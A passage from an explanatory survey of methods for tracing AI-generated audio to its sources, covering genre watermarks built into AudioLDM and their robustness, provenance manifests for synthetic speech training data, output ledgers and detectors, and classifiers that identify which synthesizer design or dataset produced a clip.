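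Ordinary training did not pass the marks on, and the decoder found the right genre mark in only 0.1% of marked outputs. Yang and colleagues then added a loss that penalized unreadable marks, which raised the figure to 83.6%. The system recognized the model more reliably, with a 97% F1 score, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. These results are for the smaller of two versions of AudioLDM. With the larger one, the decoder found 75.8% of the genre marks.

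Editing the smaller version's output had the following effects on the genre marks:

| Change to the generated music | AUC | Genre marks found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.915 | 83.6% |
| AAC compression | 0.913 | 83.0% |
| Resampling | 0.908 | 82.0% |
| Pink noise | 0.848 | 70.0% |
| White noise | 0.795 | 59.5% |

Everyday compression did almost no damage to the marks, but noise hid many of them. The model itself has learned to produce the marks, so someone who downloads it can't avoid them by deleting a separate watermarking program. Sixteen listeners rated the marked music slightly worse than the unmarked, at 60.7 against 62.2 out of 100 for the smaller version of the model and 60.2 against 64.2 for the larger. Yang and colleagues describe the ratings as statistically indistinguishable, but a test with so few listeners could miss a small loss of quality.

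It is less clear what a genre mark proves. Each training clip came with a description such as "This is a jazz music piece", so the model could learn to add the jazz mark whenever a prompt asks for jazz. If rock recordings had also influenced the drumming, the mark would not show it. A speech synthesizer could likewise learn to add speaker 40's mark to every sentence in that voice, even if other speakers' recordings had helped to produce it. To show that the mark follows influence, researchers would need to put different marks on two collections of similar music, give both the same descriptions, and then run a removal test.

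DualMark can identify only sources that someone labelled before training. All the clips in a genre share one code, so it can't identify an individual recording. The codes are seven bits long, so there are only 128 of them, and giving each of VALL-E's roughly 7,000 narrators a separate code would take 13 bits. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and say it is not yet known whether the method works for speech.

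### Manifests for synthetic recordings

A developer can instead leave the generator unchanged and keep a manifest, a list that links each clip to whatever produced it. The manifest does not affect sound quality and takes up little space. At one kilobyte per five-second clip, a manifest for ZONOS2's training audio would need about 4.5 terabytes, less than 1% of the size of the uncompressed recordings.

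Manifests are especially useful when the training data is itself synthetic. Chang and Zhu audited Japanese speech about patient care that started from 32 handwritten scenarios. Software turned these into notes, lists of required facts, spoken dialogue and finally audio. The auditors reviewed 113 clips, about an hour and a half of speech, and found that every clip had a linked transcript, notes and fact list. The training manifests also had fixed versions, so nobody could change their contents unnoticed.

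One could therefore follow an item into a training run, but not establish exactly how software had made it. Besides lacking the exact software versions, the records had three other gaps:

- One prompt for checking the text had no version number.
- A combined file hid the original scenarios of some items.
- A later batch had no record of the speech-recognition check.

Gaps like these are hard to fill later. If a company updates a model without changing its name, a clip labelled only with that name could have come from either version.

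The manifest also has to state what each link means. Suppose it lists scenario A beside a clip. Scenario A may have produced the clip, or scenario B may have produced an identical clip and someone later attached A as a label. Unless the manifest distinguishes "generated-from" from other links, both cases leave the same record, and no one can later work out which occurred. Quality labels need the same precision. A single "error" column would have confused two groups in this collection: clips with an automatic warning about a possible mismatch, which stayed in the training data, and clips with deliberately planted errors, which did not.

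Chang and Zhu conclude that such records are necessary but not sufficient for attribution. A complete manifest shows which scenario could have affected a model's behavior and by what route, but only a removal experiment or an influence estimate can show whether it did. Their claim that records are necessary holds for tracing behavior back to a scenario or an upstream generator, but is too strong for the influence of a clip itself, since one can remove the clip and retrain without knowing which software made it.

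### Recognizing the generator

Other records identify only the system that produced an output. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes an ideal ledger that records every prompt a model receives and every response it gives. A company could check whether its model had generated a passage by searching the ledger for an exact match. But the company would have to store all its users' conversations, and it couldn't log the output of copies of the model that people run on their own computers.

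A developer can also make the output recognizable. Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceable TTS*, trained the synthesizer F5-TTS together with a detector. F5-TTS learned to make its speech easier to detect, whereas a generator trained with a detector usually learns to fool it. The synthesizer's ordinary loss kept the quality from falling. The detector can identify whether that version of F5-TTS produced a clip, but not which recordings the model learned from.

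Without a ledger or a mark, investigators can use a classifier that compares a clip with known outputs of different synthesizers. Such a classifier can succeed without identifying the training data. In *Understanding the Strengths and Weaknesses of SSL Models*, Pîrlogeanu, Stan and Cucu (2026) used ten saved versions of each of four synthesizer designs, all trained on the same woman's recordings. Their classifier recognized the design with an F1 score of 0.98, but it can't have told the designs apart by their training data, which was the same for all four.

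The classifier was much worse at identifying the exact version, scoring about 0.5, compared with 0.025 for guessing. Pîrlogeanu and colleagues also fine-tuned the synthesizers on 500 recordings of another woman. When the classifier had examples only from the original versions, its score for recognizing the design fell to 0.36 or 0.66, depending on which speech network it used. The new training data had changed the sound enough to confuse the classifier, but its errors don't show what that data was.

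The classifier in *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* compares each clip with short patches taken from examples in its own training set, and can display the best match as the reason for its decision. Those examples are outputs of the synthesizers it has learned to recognize, not the human recordings the synthesizers were trained on, so the match does not show which recordings a voice came from.

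*Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes* comes closer to identifying training data because its classifier represents a synthesizer's design and training dataset separately. Given five sample clips from each source, the classifier matched new clips to the right combination of design and dataset with an F1 score of 84.5%. It relies on existing labels for whole datasets. The results suggest that a synthesizer's design leaves a more reliable trace than its training data.
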